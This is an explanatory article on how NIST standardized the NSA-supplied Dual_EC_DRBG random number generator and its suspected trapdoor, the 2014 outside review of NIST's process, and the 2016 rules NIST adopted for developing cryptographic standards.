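# NIST's reforms after Dual_EC_DRBG: the 2014 outside review and the rules for making cryptographic standards

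## How did a suspect algorithm become a NIST standard?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its work includes writing the cryptographic standards that federal computer systems outside national security use to encrypt data, sign documents and generate keys. In 2006 it published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. Several cryptographers pointed out that whoever had picked the generator's constants could know a secret, called a trapdoor, that would let them defeat its security. NIST kept the algorithm anyway. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and many cryptographers concluded that the NSA had planted such a trapdoor. NIST withdrew the algorithm, let outside experts examine what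 had gone wrong, and in 2016 published written rules for how it makes cryptographic standards.

The NSA protects US government communications and also intercepts and decodes foreign ones, which is called signals intelligence (SIGINT). These jobs conflict because protection requires strong standards, while interception is easier with weak ones, particularly if nobody outside the agency has noticed the weakness. Federal law nevertheless requires NIST to consult the NSA, and for a long time NIST could not have developed cryptographic standards without its help. When NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, called for a national encryption algorithm in 1973, it had no cryptographer on staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. Citing an internal NSA history, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) report in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that pressure from the agency forced a 56-bit key on the resulting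 Data Encryption Standard, although IBM, the designer, had wanted 64 bits.

NIST publishes two kinds of standards. The Secretary of Commerce approves Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which bind federal agencies. NIST issues Special Publications (SPs) itself, as guidelines. Dual_EC_DRBG appeared in SP 800-90, which NIST later renamed SP 800-90A, and it never became a FIPS, although Kostyuk and Landau call it one. Special Publications still had force in practice, because vendors who sell to the government need a certificate from NIST's validation programme. Since 1995, laboratories in that programme have tested cryptographic products against NIST's standards (the governing one is FIPS 140).

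None of this binds private companies, let alone foreign ones, yet companies all over the world build NIST's algorithms into their products. One reason is the size of the federal market, since vendors that have to meet federal requirements would rather sell the same product to everyone. NIST's standards are also free to download, while many other organisations charge for theirs. And NIST had earned a good reputation, chiefly through open contests such as the one that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, in which cryptographers anywhere could submit designs and attack each other's. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed NIST's work, wrote that many in the field had considered its recommendations the "gold standard". His assessment is part of *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's main outside advisory committee, the Visiting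 Committee on Advanced Technology.

### How the trapdoor works

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but computers are bad at producing unpredictable numbers. They usually collect a little physical randomness and use a fixed algorithm to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. NIST calls such an algorithm a deterministic random bit generator, the DRBG in Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state, that changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output, so the output must not reveal the state. Some of this output is public. At the start of an encrypted web connection, for instance, a server typically sends a random value unencrypted and draws a secret key from the same generator.

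Dual_EC_DRBG does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation and that one can add together to get further points. Write sP for the sum of s copies of the point P. Computing sP from s is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to get back from sP to s. The algorithm has two such points, P and Q, as its constants. In the smallest version the state s is a 256-bit number. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the steps, in which x( ) stands for the x-coordinate of a point:

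1. Replace s with x(sP).
2. Using the new s, compute r = x(sQ).
3. Drop the top 16 bits of r and output the other 240.

Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Some such d always exists. If P and Q came out of an honest random process nobody could find it, but a designer who made one point by multiplying the other by a secret number would have it from the outset. That person needs to see only one full output. There are 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities for the missing bits, and for each candidate value of r the curve equation either gives a matching y-coordinate or shows that no such point exists. The right candidate yields the point sQ (or its mirror image, which serves just as well). Multiplying by d then gives

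d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and x(sP) is the generator's next state. From there the eavesdropper runs the same algorithm as the victim, and weeds out wrong candidates by checking predictions against whatever the victim sends next.

Nobody outside the NSA knows d for the published constants, so a direct demonstration is impossible. In 2014, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers replaced the constants in real software libraries with ones whose d they knew, then attacked encrypted web connections. Against the C version of BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security, the attack took under three seconds on a cluster of 16 processors. Against the Java version it took up to 64 minutes, because the connections exposed fewer consecutive bits and left more to guess.

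The generator's output was also statistically biased. Each 240-bit output is part of a 256-bit x-coordinate of a point on the curve. There are 65,536 ways to fill in the missing 16 bits, and about half of them, roughly 32,768, give a genuine x-coordinate. The exact count typically varies by about 0.4 per cent from one output to another, and outputs with a higher count come up slightly more often. This matters little for most uses, but it breaks the basic requirement that nobody should be able to tell the output from true randomness.

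Dropping many more bits would have dealt with both problems. If the algorithm had discarded 128 bits instead of 16, each output would have corresponded to so many full values that their number would have varied by only about one part in 2^64. The holder of d would have had 2^128 candidates to try, too many for any computer. NIST staff told the 2014 reviewers that the bias and the trapdoor were distinct defects, but that fixing the bias would have made the trapdoor impractical. The change would have cut the output per step by about half, in a generator that was already thousands of times slower than its rivals.

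### From X9 to SP 800-90

The algorithm's path to standardization began at Accredited Standards Committee X9, which writes voluntary standards for the financial industry. NIST and the NSA both took part in its random number project, X9.82. Sources disagree on the early dates. Felten writes that NIST joined in 2003, while Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven and a fellow reviewer, says NIST started in 1999. According to the minutes of NIST's own briefing, NIST supplied the editor from the project's beginning in 1998. John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who co-wrote SP 800-90, also dates the start to around 1998, but writes in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the project moved slowly until around 2003, when Kelsey joined. The project therefore probably began in 1998, with serious work starting in 2003.

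By 2003 the X9 draft included Dual_EC_DRBG, with its constants already fixed. That year the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft of its own on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The US delegation objected to the entire ISO draft and proposed replacing it with a 153-page text based on X9.82. ISO adopted a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005. Few academics would have seen any of this, because X9 charges for membership and documents, and ISO's members are national standards bodies.

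NIST had its own reasons for wanting new generators. The government's approved list was short and the generators on it had known design weaknesses, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST decided to turn the X9 material into its own publication because X9 was slow, kept its documents closed to the public, and did not provide for FIPS validation, according to Kelsey's December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. The first SP 800-90 contained four generators, two of which NIST had designed and concentrated on. The NSA had contributed the other two, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

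On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson of the company Entrust, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that July, to ask where the constant Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret that opens the trapdoor. Johnson added that one could also generate Q in a way that left no such key, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance at the time, which is believable, since nobody had yet described the attack in public. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for the NSA to forbid discussion of a safer method.

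In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who were taking part in the X9 discussions, filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor and ways to prevent it. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that Brown and Vanstone told the committee, but Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did so the same year. The NSA replied that October that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* (Woit, 2014) quotes this phrase from NIST's slides.

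The obvious fix, as Kelsey later acknowledged, was to generate new constants in a verifiably random way, for instance by hashing a published seed, so that nobody could know d. NIST didn't do this because the algorithm was already in use. At least one vendor had built it with the original points, the Department of Defense was using it, and the NSA wanted its devices to qualify for FIPS validation. This was a weak argument, because two devices can communicate even if they use different random number generators. As Preneel pointed out, NIST could therefore have allowed other constants without breaking existing devices. It could also have recommended a new Q while still permitting the NSA's Q in the NSA's own equipment.

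NIST instead added an appendix with a procedure for implementers to generate their own points, but gave them little reason to use it. The text advised readers to keep the default constants "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also required the defaults in any product seeking FIPS 140-2 validation, as Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) documents. A vendor that replaced the constants for better security would therefore have lost the certificate that federal customers look for. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever used the procedure.

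NIST published its draft in December 2005 and took public comments until 1 February 2006. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was more biased than the designers had allowed for. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven published a stronger attack. They too saw that releasing fewer bits would stop it, but said this would not prove the generator secure or give anyone a reason to use it. Both papers missed the deadline, but NIST accepted other late comments. According to Felten, NIST left the bias in at the NSA's urging. SP 800-90 came out in June 2006 with the algorithm unchanged.

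In March 2007, NIST published a revision, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*. Its title page names only those two NIST employees, and the NSA's co-authors appear in the acknowledgements. The revised Dual_EC_DRBG updates its state once more at the end of each request. The official reason was to prevent anyone who steals the state from working out the numbers just produced. Some products mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the state at each request, and under the 2006 text that mixing often broke the link between a short output and the next state, which the trapdoor relied on. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that the extra update restored this link and made the trapdoor usable again. They also describe a simpler change that would have given the same protection against theft.

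That August, Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, presented the possible trapdoor in a short talk at Crypto 2007, the field's main annual conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the warning in *Wired* in November and advised readers not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone held the secret numbers, and left the standard unchanged.

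Most academics assumed that nobody would use the algorithm. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in a 2014 talk that the agency wanted Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for its own use and thought it too ugly and slow to attract anyone else. His account is hard to reconcile with a December 2013 Reuters report that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the algorithm the default in BSAFE. More than 50 validated products eventually included it, though NIST cautions that this does not show wide use.

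### NIST's own diagnosis

On 29 May 2014 Kelsey and Elaine Barker, who co-wrote SP 800-90, explained all this to the Committee of Visitors, seven outside experts the Visiting Committee had recruited. Kelsey later summarised the causes they gave.

The first problem NIST staff described to the reviewers was misplaced trust in the NSA. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on staff and relied on the NSA's expertise. One of Kelsey's internal drafts for X9.82 shows this reliance. In the passage recommending Dual_EC_DRBG to cautious designers, Kelsey told colleagues in a note, "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. An earlier note in the same draft asks for help from "one of the NSA guys".

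According to NIST, the editing committee was also insular and ignored or played down outside criticism. One member championed Dual_EC_DRBG and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Felten remarked that groups that work by compromise often accept a proposal with one determined backer if it seems harmless, and that NIST then adopted too much of X9's text without evaluating it independently. People raised the same problems repeatedly over the years, but nobody tracked them to a decision, and each author filed documents in their own way or not at all. These gaps in the records also made it harder for the reviewers to check NIST's reconstruction of events.

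The lack of expertise explains only part of what happened. It accounts for NIST's deference in 2004, when Kelsey did not see what Johnson's answer implied. But after Ferguson's warning in 2005, even a non-specialist could have understood the danger, since the attack comes down to the one line of algebra above. Kelsey's slides record that the members understood the point but did not think it a real threat. They lacked any suspicion of the NSA. Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World, in *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, that before September 2013 NIST "did not know that there was a back door". That may well be true, but NIST conceded to the reviewers that its staff had asked the wrong question. They had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", when they needed to ask whether a NIST standard should contain an algorithm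 in which somebody could have hidden one.

### Withdrawal

*The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* reported on the leaked documents on 5 September 2013. In one memo, the NSA called its handling of the standard "a challenge in finesse". Five days later NIST reopened SP 800-90A for public comment, and in a bulletin that month it strongly recommended that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In November it began an internal review of how it develops cryptographic standards.

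Removing the algorithm from the standard took longer. NIST issued a draft without it on 21 April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence (NIST 2014). Comments on that draft closed on 23 May, and a second round followed at the end of the year. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the final version, SP 800-90A Revision 1, appeared on 24 June 2015 and kept the three other generators. This was 21 months after NIST had told everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and almost eight years after the talk at Crypto.

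## What did the 2014 outside review find and recommend?

NIST staff did a technical review of SP 800-90 and retraced how they had developed it, but NIST never opened a formal investigation. It looked to outsiders for an independent judgement, and in February 2014 its director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) to provide one. No federal employee can sit on the VCAT, but its independence is limited because NIST's director appoints its members (VCAT, *2014 Annual Report*, 2015).

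The VCAT gave the task to its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, led by Roberto Padovani of the chip company Qualcomm, and the subcommittee recruited the seven members of the Committee of Visitors. Besides Felten and Preneel, the members were Ron Rivest of MIT, who co-invented the RSA algorithm; Vint Cerf of Google, an internet pioneer; Steve Lipner, who ran software security at Microsoft; Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk and legal officer; and Fran Schrotter, chief operating officer of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits X9. In his charge of 24 April, Gallagher asked them to assess how NIST develops cryptographic standards and whether its existing publications followed its principles.

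Each visitor had to write a separate report. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that give the government collective advice to have a charter. The VCAT has one but the visitors did not, so NIST told them on their first call that they could not issue a consensus report. Separate reports were probably better, since the seven differ in ways that a joint text would have hidden.

The review was short. According to the minutes that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published with the reports, the visitors held two conference calls, on 30 April and 8 May, and one full-day meeting at NIST on 29 May. Three of them joined that meeting remotely, and Richey, who missed it, had a separate session in June. NIST gave the visitors a briefing book with short summaries of 24 publications and expected them to spot-check a few. The visitors worried that readers would take silence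 about a standard as approval, and agreed that disclaimers would be useful. They also asked whether anyone from the NSA would attend on 29 May, and NIST contacted the agency, but no one from it attended.

More seriously, the visitors had to work largely without original documents. NIST was already preparing its emails and drafts for release under the Freedom of Information Act, and would not hand them over until lawyers had cleared them. The NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST, and NIST could only ask it to hurry. NIST could show uncleared files to Padovani's subcommittee, whose members counted as special government employees, but not to the experts the subcommittee had recruited. The first batch reached the visitors on 10 June, according to NIST's page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016). Five of the seven reports carry earlier dates. Felten offered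 to revise his if the files warranted it, but Padovani's slides, *VCAT Subcommittee on Cybersecurity Report to the VCAT* (2014), mention only editorial changes to the reports after 20 June.

### Sabotage, negligence or misplaced trust?

Of the reviewers, Rivest was the most certain that the NSA had acted deliberately. His note on SP 800-90A begins "The smoking gun", and he thought that Dual_EC_DRBG "almost certainly" contained a trapdoor for the NSA's use. Felten considered this "highly likely" and cited a leaked document describing an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards.

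Lipner, on the other hand, saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the algorithm. This carries less weight than it might seem to, because Lipner was commenting on NIST's account of its own history, did not write as a cryptographer, and had heard nothing from the NSA. Lipner also saw no clear justification for the NSA's secrecy about how it had generated the constants, since it could have used a secure method and published it.

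Rivest and Felten disagreed about who else could exploit the trapdoor. Rivest thought Dual_EC_DRBG was designed so that only the NSA could use its trapdoor, as long as the agency kept its secret number safe and nobody else could compute it. Felten argued that every suspected trapdoor in NIST's standards made users less secure against other attackers too. The Dual_EC_DRBG standard let software vendors choose their own constants, so a vendor or a malicious employee could have created a private trapdoor. Felten therefore set aside the question of whether a trapdoor that only the NSA could use might be justified, as some people argue. Rivest wrote that the government would need open democratic approval for such a scheme and would probably never get it.

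Most of the visitors judged NIST kindly. Felten concluded that its staff had sincerely believed there was no trapdoor, but faulted them for deferring to the NSA. Cerf thought the staff had probably been too hard on themselves. Richey found their explanation plausible but could not rule out others. Preneel was the harshest. He concluded that NIST had been negligent, and that there was too little information to say whether it had been complicit. Gallagher had assured Representative Alan Grayson that NIST would never deliberately weaken a standard. But Preneel noticed that when Grayson asked how NIST responded to experts' warnings in 2006, Gallagher described what it did in September 2013 instead. Preneel also raised the possibility that NIST's staff or managers had been pressured, and wasn't sure that such pressure would have left a written trace.

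Preneel's position seems closest to what the evidence could support. Several visitors praised NIST's candour, but the case for its good faith rested mainly on what its own staff told them. Kelsey's 2004 email asking where Q came from does favour the innocent reading, because somebody involved in the scheme would have had little reason to ask. But it only helps to clear Kelsey, not anyone more senior.

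### What the visitors wanted changed

Five of the seven reviewers asked for more cryptographic expertise at NIST. Rivest recommended at least two cryptographers for each standard, starting with a team of about 40. NIST had "just a handful" at the time.

Felten's most distinctive proposal was that NIST should design standards to resist trapdoors. For Dual_EC_DRBG, this would have taken one extra step, passing the generator's output through a one-way function (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) before releasing it. The holder of the secret number could then no longer work back to the internal state. Where NIST cannot exclude a trapdoor, Felten wanted it to disclose the risk in the standard and explain how to reduce it. This approach doesn't depend on judging the NSA's motives correctly, but it does need staff who can recognise where a trapdoor might be hidden.

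Rivest wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any current standard would become unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knows about it. If the agency refused to answer, he thought NIST should treat every standard with significant NSA input as tainted and replace it early, unless the standard had a security proof that cryptographers accepted. But an agency willing to plant a trapdoor would presumably also lie about it, so NIST could not have relied much on a reassuring answer.

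Most of the other proposals concerned procedure:

- Lipner wanted NIST to log every concern in something like the bug-tracking systems of large software projects, and to resolve all of them before publication. Managers would check the log at each milestone.
- Richey treated the NSA's two missions as a conflict of interest, which creates an appearance of impropriety even if nobody misbehaves. NIST could disclose the provenance of the NSA's contributions, have someone else review them, and exclude the agency from final decisions about them.
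- Preneel proposed a scientific advisory board with public reports. Preneel also thought NIST was publishing more standards than outside researchers had time to examine.
- Schrotter recommended audits, a written appeals process, and rules to stop any one participant from dominating.

Schrotter's measures probably wouldn't have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG. They resemble what ANSI already expects of the committees it accredits, including X9, where the algorithm first got through. An audit can find that everyone followed the procedure and still miss a bad algorithm. With Lipner's log, someone at NIST would have had to write down why the agency was keeping constants that nobody outside the NSA could vouch for. That might have been enough, although members of the X9 group had understood the danger and dismissed it. Richey's exclusion rule addresses the problem more directly, because it would have kept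 the NSA out of the decision on its own constants, P and Q.

Lipner and Richey gave opposite advice on what NIST should do when it and the NSA cannot agree. Lipner wanted NIST to escalate such disputes, through a process led by the White House, to executive branch officials who could weigh national security against economic competitiveness and the country's reputation. Richey advised against appealing to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's exclusive commitment to technical merit and impartiality. White House officials could hardly meet that condition, since their job includes balancing intelligence needs against other interests.

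Lipner had a point that NIST's technical staff should not have to face the NSA alone, and the president can in any case overrule a FIPS. But Lipner's first principle was "security first", and sending disputes to higher officials would let them weaken a standard for reasons unrelated to its users' security. Felten had a related worry about the 1989 agreement between the two agencies. It let either side escalate a dispute as far as the president and froze NIST's work in the meantime, which in practice could have given the NSA a veto.

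### The VCAT's own recommendations

The VCAT met on 14 July 2014 and adopted the subcommittee's report unanimously. The whole meeting took 40 minutes, according to its *Minutes of the July 14, 2014, Meeting* (2014). The committee's findings and recommendations fill about two pages, in four groups:

1. **Openness and transparency.** NIST should document its work more carefully, involve more outside cryptographers, and hold open competitions where appropriate.
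2. **Independent strength.** It should "strive to increase" its expert staff and make more use of academics and other outside experts.
3. **The NSA.** NIST may seek the agency's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when warranted. Senior managers should review the requirement to consult the NSA, and request changes where it gets in the way of good standards.
4. **Technical and other issues.** NIST should work out with the cryptographic community how to handle the visitors' technical proposals, and take their procedural ones into account.

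This is much milder than what the visitors wrote. The Visiting Committee's own findings refer to "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" and never mention a trapdoor. Felten had insisted that NIST must not defer to the NSA on security, Rivest wanted all their communications about standards in writing and on the public record, and Preneel thought that NIST should ideally have no duty to coordinate with the NSA. The four groups include none of this, nor do they include Rivest's staffing target, Preneel's advisory board or Richey's controls. Those two pages also omit that two of the reviewers believed the NSA had probably sabotaged a NIST standard.

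The committee asked NIST to consider everything the visitors had recommended and report back. Padovani called this the "union" of the recommendations, though some of them conflict. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) quotes Tony Haymet, the VCAT's chair, calling the task "mission impossible", a comment about resources. Willie May, by then NIST's acting director, agreed in NIST's press release that the agency needed stronger cryptographic capabilities of its own. In February 2015 NIST replied to many of the recommendations, but not to Rivest's call for full disclosure by the NSA or Preneel's proposal for an advisory board.

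### The NSA's elliptic curves

The visitors also considered whether the NSA could have hidden trapdoors elsewhere. Suspicion fell mainly on 15 elliptic curves that the NSA had generated and that NIST had recommended since 2000 in FIPS 186, its digital signature standard. These curves matter far more in practice than Dual_EC_DRBG. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points out that two of them, P-256 and P-384, are the curves used in the elliptic-curve certificates that secure much of the web.

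The most widely used of these curves have the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime p. To choose b, the NSA took a 160-bit number called a seed and ran it through the hash function SHA-1 to produce a number c. It then picked b so that b²c ≡ −27 (mod p). Anyone can repeat this calculation, and NIST confirmed that the curves come from their seeds. Since nobody can feasibly run SHA-1 backwards, the NSA could not have started with a curve it liked and found a seed to match.

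But the NSA could have tried many seeds. In Felten's hypothetical, the NSA secretly knew how to break one in every million curves that everyone else considered strong. It would have needed about a million attempts, on average, to find a breakable curve, and could then have given NIST the seed that produced it. NIST could not tell the visitors how many seeds the NSA had tried.

This suspicion is still weaker than the one about Dual_EC_DRBG, where the secret number certainly exists and the only question is whether the NSA has it. A trapdoor in the curves would require a mathematical weakness that nobody outside the NSA has found, and it would have to affect enough curves for the agency to find a weak one by trial and error. NIST's Dustin Moody told the visitors that researchers knew of no such class of curves, and Preneel reported that most experts did not believe in a trapdoor. A trapdoor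 would also have been risky for the NSA, because it has approved one of the curves, P-384, for protecting national security systems, and foreign mathematicians might discover the same weakness.

The seeds' origin is still unclear. Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who died in early 2023, apparently generated them in 1997. The story among cryptographers is that they are SHA-1 hashes of some variation on "Give Jerry a raise". Schneier reported in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that there was a prize of about $12,000 for recovering the original phrases. Finding them would make a hidden search less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since someone could have tried a million variations of a phrase.

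The visitors proposed different solutions. Felten wanted NIST to generate new curves through a public random process and keep allowing the old ones for compatibility. Rivest saw little reason to specify curves at all and wanted NIST to explain how users could choose their own. Preneel argued that shared curves make mass surveillance easier even if they were generated honestly. Once an attacker has done the heavy computation needed to break one key on a curve, breaking further keys on the same curve takes very little work. He suggested that NIST publish software for generating more curves.

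In its February 2015 reply, NIST called the questions about the curves' provenance legitimate but said it knew of no attacks on the curves when used correctly. It had already announced a re-evaluation in August 2014. A workshop and a call for comments followed in 2015, a draft in 2019, and the final FIPS 186-5 on 3 February 2023, eight and a half years after the review. The curves are now in a companion publication. *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) also added Edwards25519 and Edwards448, which match curves already specified by a research group linked to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The designers of those curves chose the coefficients for efficiency, without using a seed that someone could manipulate.

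NIST kept the NSA's P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 curves with their original seeds. It deprecated the curves over binary fields because industry made little use of them. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 186-5, Digital Signature Standard* (2023) cites a VCAT recommendation to "generate a new set of elliptic curves". The wording is Felten's, and NIST did not really follow it, since it adopted existing curves instead of holding a public process to generate new ones. Users can now sign documents without relying on the NSA's seeds. For agreeing on encryption keys, however, the only non-deprecated curves that Chen and colleagues list as recommended are the four P curves.

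FIPS 186-5 did more to address another weakness that Rivest and Preneel had both criticised. The older signature algorithms, DSA and ECDSA, need a fresh random number for every signature, and a flawed random number generator can expose the signer's private key. Preneel had suggested computing this number from the private key and the message. NIST approved two schemes that do roughly this, a variant of ECDSA and a newer algorithm called EdDSA. It also stopped approving the NSA-designed DSA for new signatures, citing limited use and possible attacks on implementations.

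### The key-wrap modes

SP 800-38F contains two methods, KW and KWP, for encrypting one cryptographic key with another. The NSA designed them, and neither has a security proof, which is a mathematical argument that anyone who breaks the method must also break the underlying cipher. This combination worried the visitors. Felten asked NIST to consider reopening its decision to recommend the methods, and Rivest wanted a provably secure alternative. Preneel called the designs conservative but slow, preferred a method called SIV on technical grounds, and thought NIST had kept the older designs mainly because existing products used them. Preneel saw no sign of trapdoors in any of NIST's encryption modes, and recalled that NIST had once dropped RMAC, another method recommended by the NSA, after criticism.

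NIST decided in 2015 to keep both. It argued that cryptographers had analysed them well, with results that supported the security claims, and it promised to act quickly if new analysis raised concerns. The one known attack was theoretical and needed extremely long messages, which SP 800-38F already prohibited. The lack of known practical attacks is better evidence here than it was for Dual_EC_DRBG, where researchers had published the method of attack and only the secret number was missing. But NIST did not explain why it should recommend an unproven NSA design when a method with a proof could do the same job.

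## What do NIST's written rules require, and has it kept to them?

NIST had started writing down how it develops cryptographic standards before it called in the outside reviewers. It published a first draft in February 2014 and a second in January 2015. NIST planned to finish that year, but the final version, NISTIR 7977, came out on 31 March 2016. (NISTIRs are NIST reports that describe its work and don't specify algorithms.)

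### From six principles to nine

The first draft, by NIST (2014), ran to 14 pages and mostly described what the agency already did. It listed six principles: transparency, openness, technical merit, balance, integrity and continuous improvement. In an appendix on past projects, including the random number generators, NIST wrote that some cryptographers had "expressed concern" about Dual_EC_DRBG, but did not explain the concern or mention that the NSA had supplied the algorithm.

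NIST received and published comments from eighteen people and organisations. Several objected that the draft avoided the scandal that had prompted it. Susan Landau, who later co-wrote *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, urged NIST to admit that it had missed or ignored the 2007 talk at Crypto and so promoted a weak algorithm. Tanja Lange had assumed at the time that NIST was dropping the algorithm, and asked why it hadn't. Daniel Bernstein counted 73 validation certificates that NIST issued for Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014, six months after it had advised people to stop using the algorithm.

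Bernstein also thought NIST published far more than anyone could check. About 200 cryptographers had spent years on the hash function standard SHA-3, and during the same period NIST issued at least eleven other cryptographic publications. He wanted NIST to hold back each standard until there was clear evidence of adequate public review. Niels Ferguson, writing for Microsoft, predicted that much of the world market would no longer accept standards driven by NIST. He proposed an international system in which governments, companies and academics would set standards together.

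The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet protocols, asked NIST to publish the comments it received on draft SPs along with its answers, as it already did for draft FIPS. This mattered because Dual_EC_DRBG had been in an SP.

In the second draft, NIST (2015) roughly doubled the length. It added principles on usability and intellectual property, a seven-step procedure, and most of the specific duties described below. Only eight responses came in this time, which NIST (2015) also published, but several of them changed the final text:

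- Access, a digital rights group, objected that the balance principle had NIST "being aware of implications related to law enforcement and national security". NIST deleted the phrase.
- The consultant Gayn Winters thought a promise never to "knowingly" conceal a weakness was worth little, and suggested a duty to make sure that intelligence agencies' contributions did no harm. NIST kept its promise and added a version of Winters's duty that covers every organisation.
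- Lange asked what NIST meant by disclosing comments "in accordance with applicable law". NIST named the exceptions, which are proprietary information and anything covered by privacy, freedom of information or national security statutes.
- Microsoft wanted global acceptability to be a principle. Steve Lipner, one of the 2014 visitors, signed its letter. NIST confirmed that it added the principle in response to public comments.

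NIST did not adopt Winters's proposal for outside review boards that could veto a standard. Landau also did not get the admission she had asked for. NIST dropped the appendix, and the final text does not mention Dual_EC_DRBG.

The nine principles in NISTIR 7977 are transparency, openness, balance, integrity, technical merit, global acceptability, usability, continuous improvement, and innovation and intellectual property. Four of them address the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal most directly.

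Transparency means that anyone affected can get the essential information throughout a project, including the origin of what NIST standardizes. The integrity principle commits NIST to act as an impartial technical authority, guard against improper influence and manage conflicts of interest. Technical merit calls for a precise, formal statement of what an algorithm is supposed to achieve, supported "as far as possible" by published attempts to break it and by security proofs. NIST also says there that it will be "mindful of" policy considerations, so Access only partly succeeded in its opposition to the balance principle.

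Under "global acceptability," NIST commits to standards that other countries will accept, because American companies sell products built on them abroad. This gives NIST a commercial argument against weakening a standard, which may persuade the Commerce Department more than an appeal to principle would. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* described the document as an attempt to regain credibility after the Snowden leaks.

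### The seven steps

1. NIST identifies a need. A law, a presidential directive or a new attack can prompt a project, which should be useful to many people.
2. It announces the project, with a statement of the problem, possible approaches and a rough schedule.
3. It sets requirements and studies existing solutions. This includes analysing the design of candidate algorithms and any constants in them, and looking for security proofs.
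4. It decides whether to adopt a standards body's work, help such a body write something new, write its own standard or hold a competition, and explains the choice publicly.
5. It drafts the FIPS or SP, takes comments, and either finalises the document or revises it for another round.
6. It considers offering the result to standards bodies.
7. It reviews the publication regularly, and renews, updates or withdraws it. FIPS are due for review at least every five years, while each SP has a date that NIST sets on publication.

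The second step can come well before a draft. According to NIST's *News & Updates*, the agency announced in December 2024 that it planned to standardize Rijndael-256, a relative of the Advanced Encryption Standard that works on larger blocks of data. It gave the public six months to comment on the plan.

Most of NIST's firm duties belong to the fifth step. The public gets at least 90 days to comment on a new FIPS, and at least 30 on an SP or a small revision to a FIPS. NIST must post and answer all the comments it receives on a draft, and give public reasons for every substantive change. It must release significant analyses that others have given it, and describe where any constants in a new algorithm came from. If the law prevents it from publishing a comment that affects a standard, it must try to provide a meaningful summary. Before it adopts a standards body's work, it must consider how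 open that body's process was.

### Would the rules have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG?

If NISTIR 7977 had been in force when NIST took over the X9 draft, NIST would have had to consider how open X9 was, and X9 would have done badly. But X9's secrecy was already one of NIST's reasons for publishing the material itself, and NIST could have made the same argument under the new rules.

The rule on constants would have been harder to get around. NIST would have had to say in its public draft of December 2005 where P and Q came from, and by then the NSA's answer was that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. Any cryptographer who read this would have wondered what the NSA had kept. But the rule requires only a description, not a method that outsiders can verify, so NIST could have complied by printing the NSA's answer.

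Brown and Vanstone, who took part in the X9 discussions, described the trapdoor in their January 2005 patent application. If NIST had received a significant analysis of the trapdoor, the rules would have required it to release that analysis. The attack could then have become public before SP 800-90 came out, more than a year before the Crypto talk.

The 30-day comment period would have made no difference, because NIST had allowed longer and both papers about the generator's bias still missed the deadline. The duty to reply to comments might have helped if NIST had applied it to late ones, since NIST would have had to explain publicly why it was leaving the bias in. If Felten's account is right, an honest explanation would have mentioned the NSA. The formal statement of security claims would have made the explanation even more awkward, because the papers had shown that the generator failed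 the most obvious claim.

The 2007 revision of Dual_EC_DRBG added a step that made the trapdoor usable again in some products. The duty to give reasons for changes would not have caught this, because NIST had a respectable reason for the step and could have published it.

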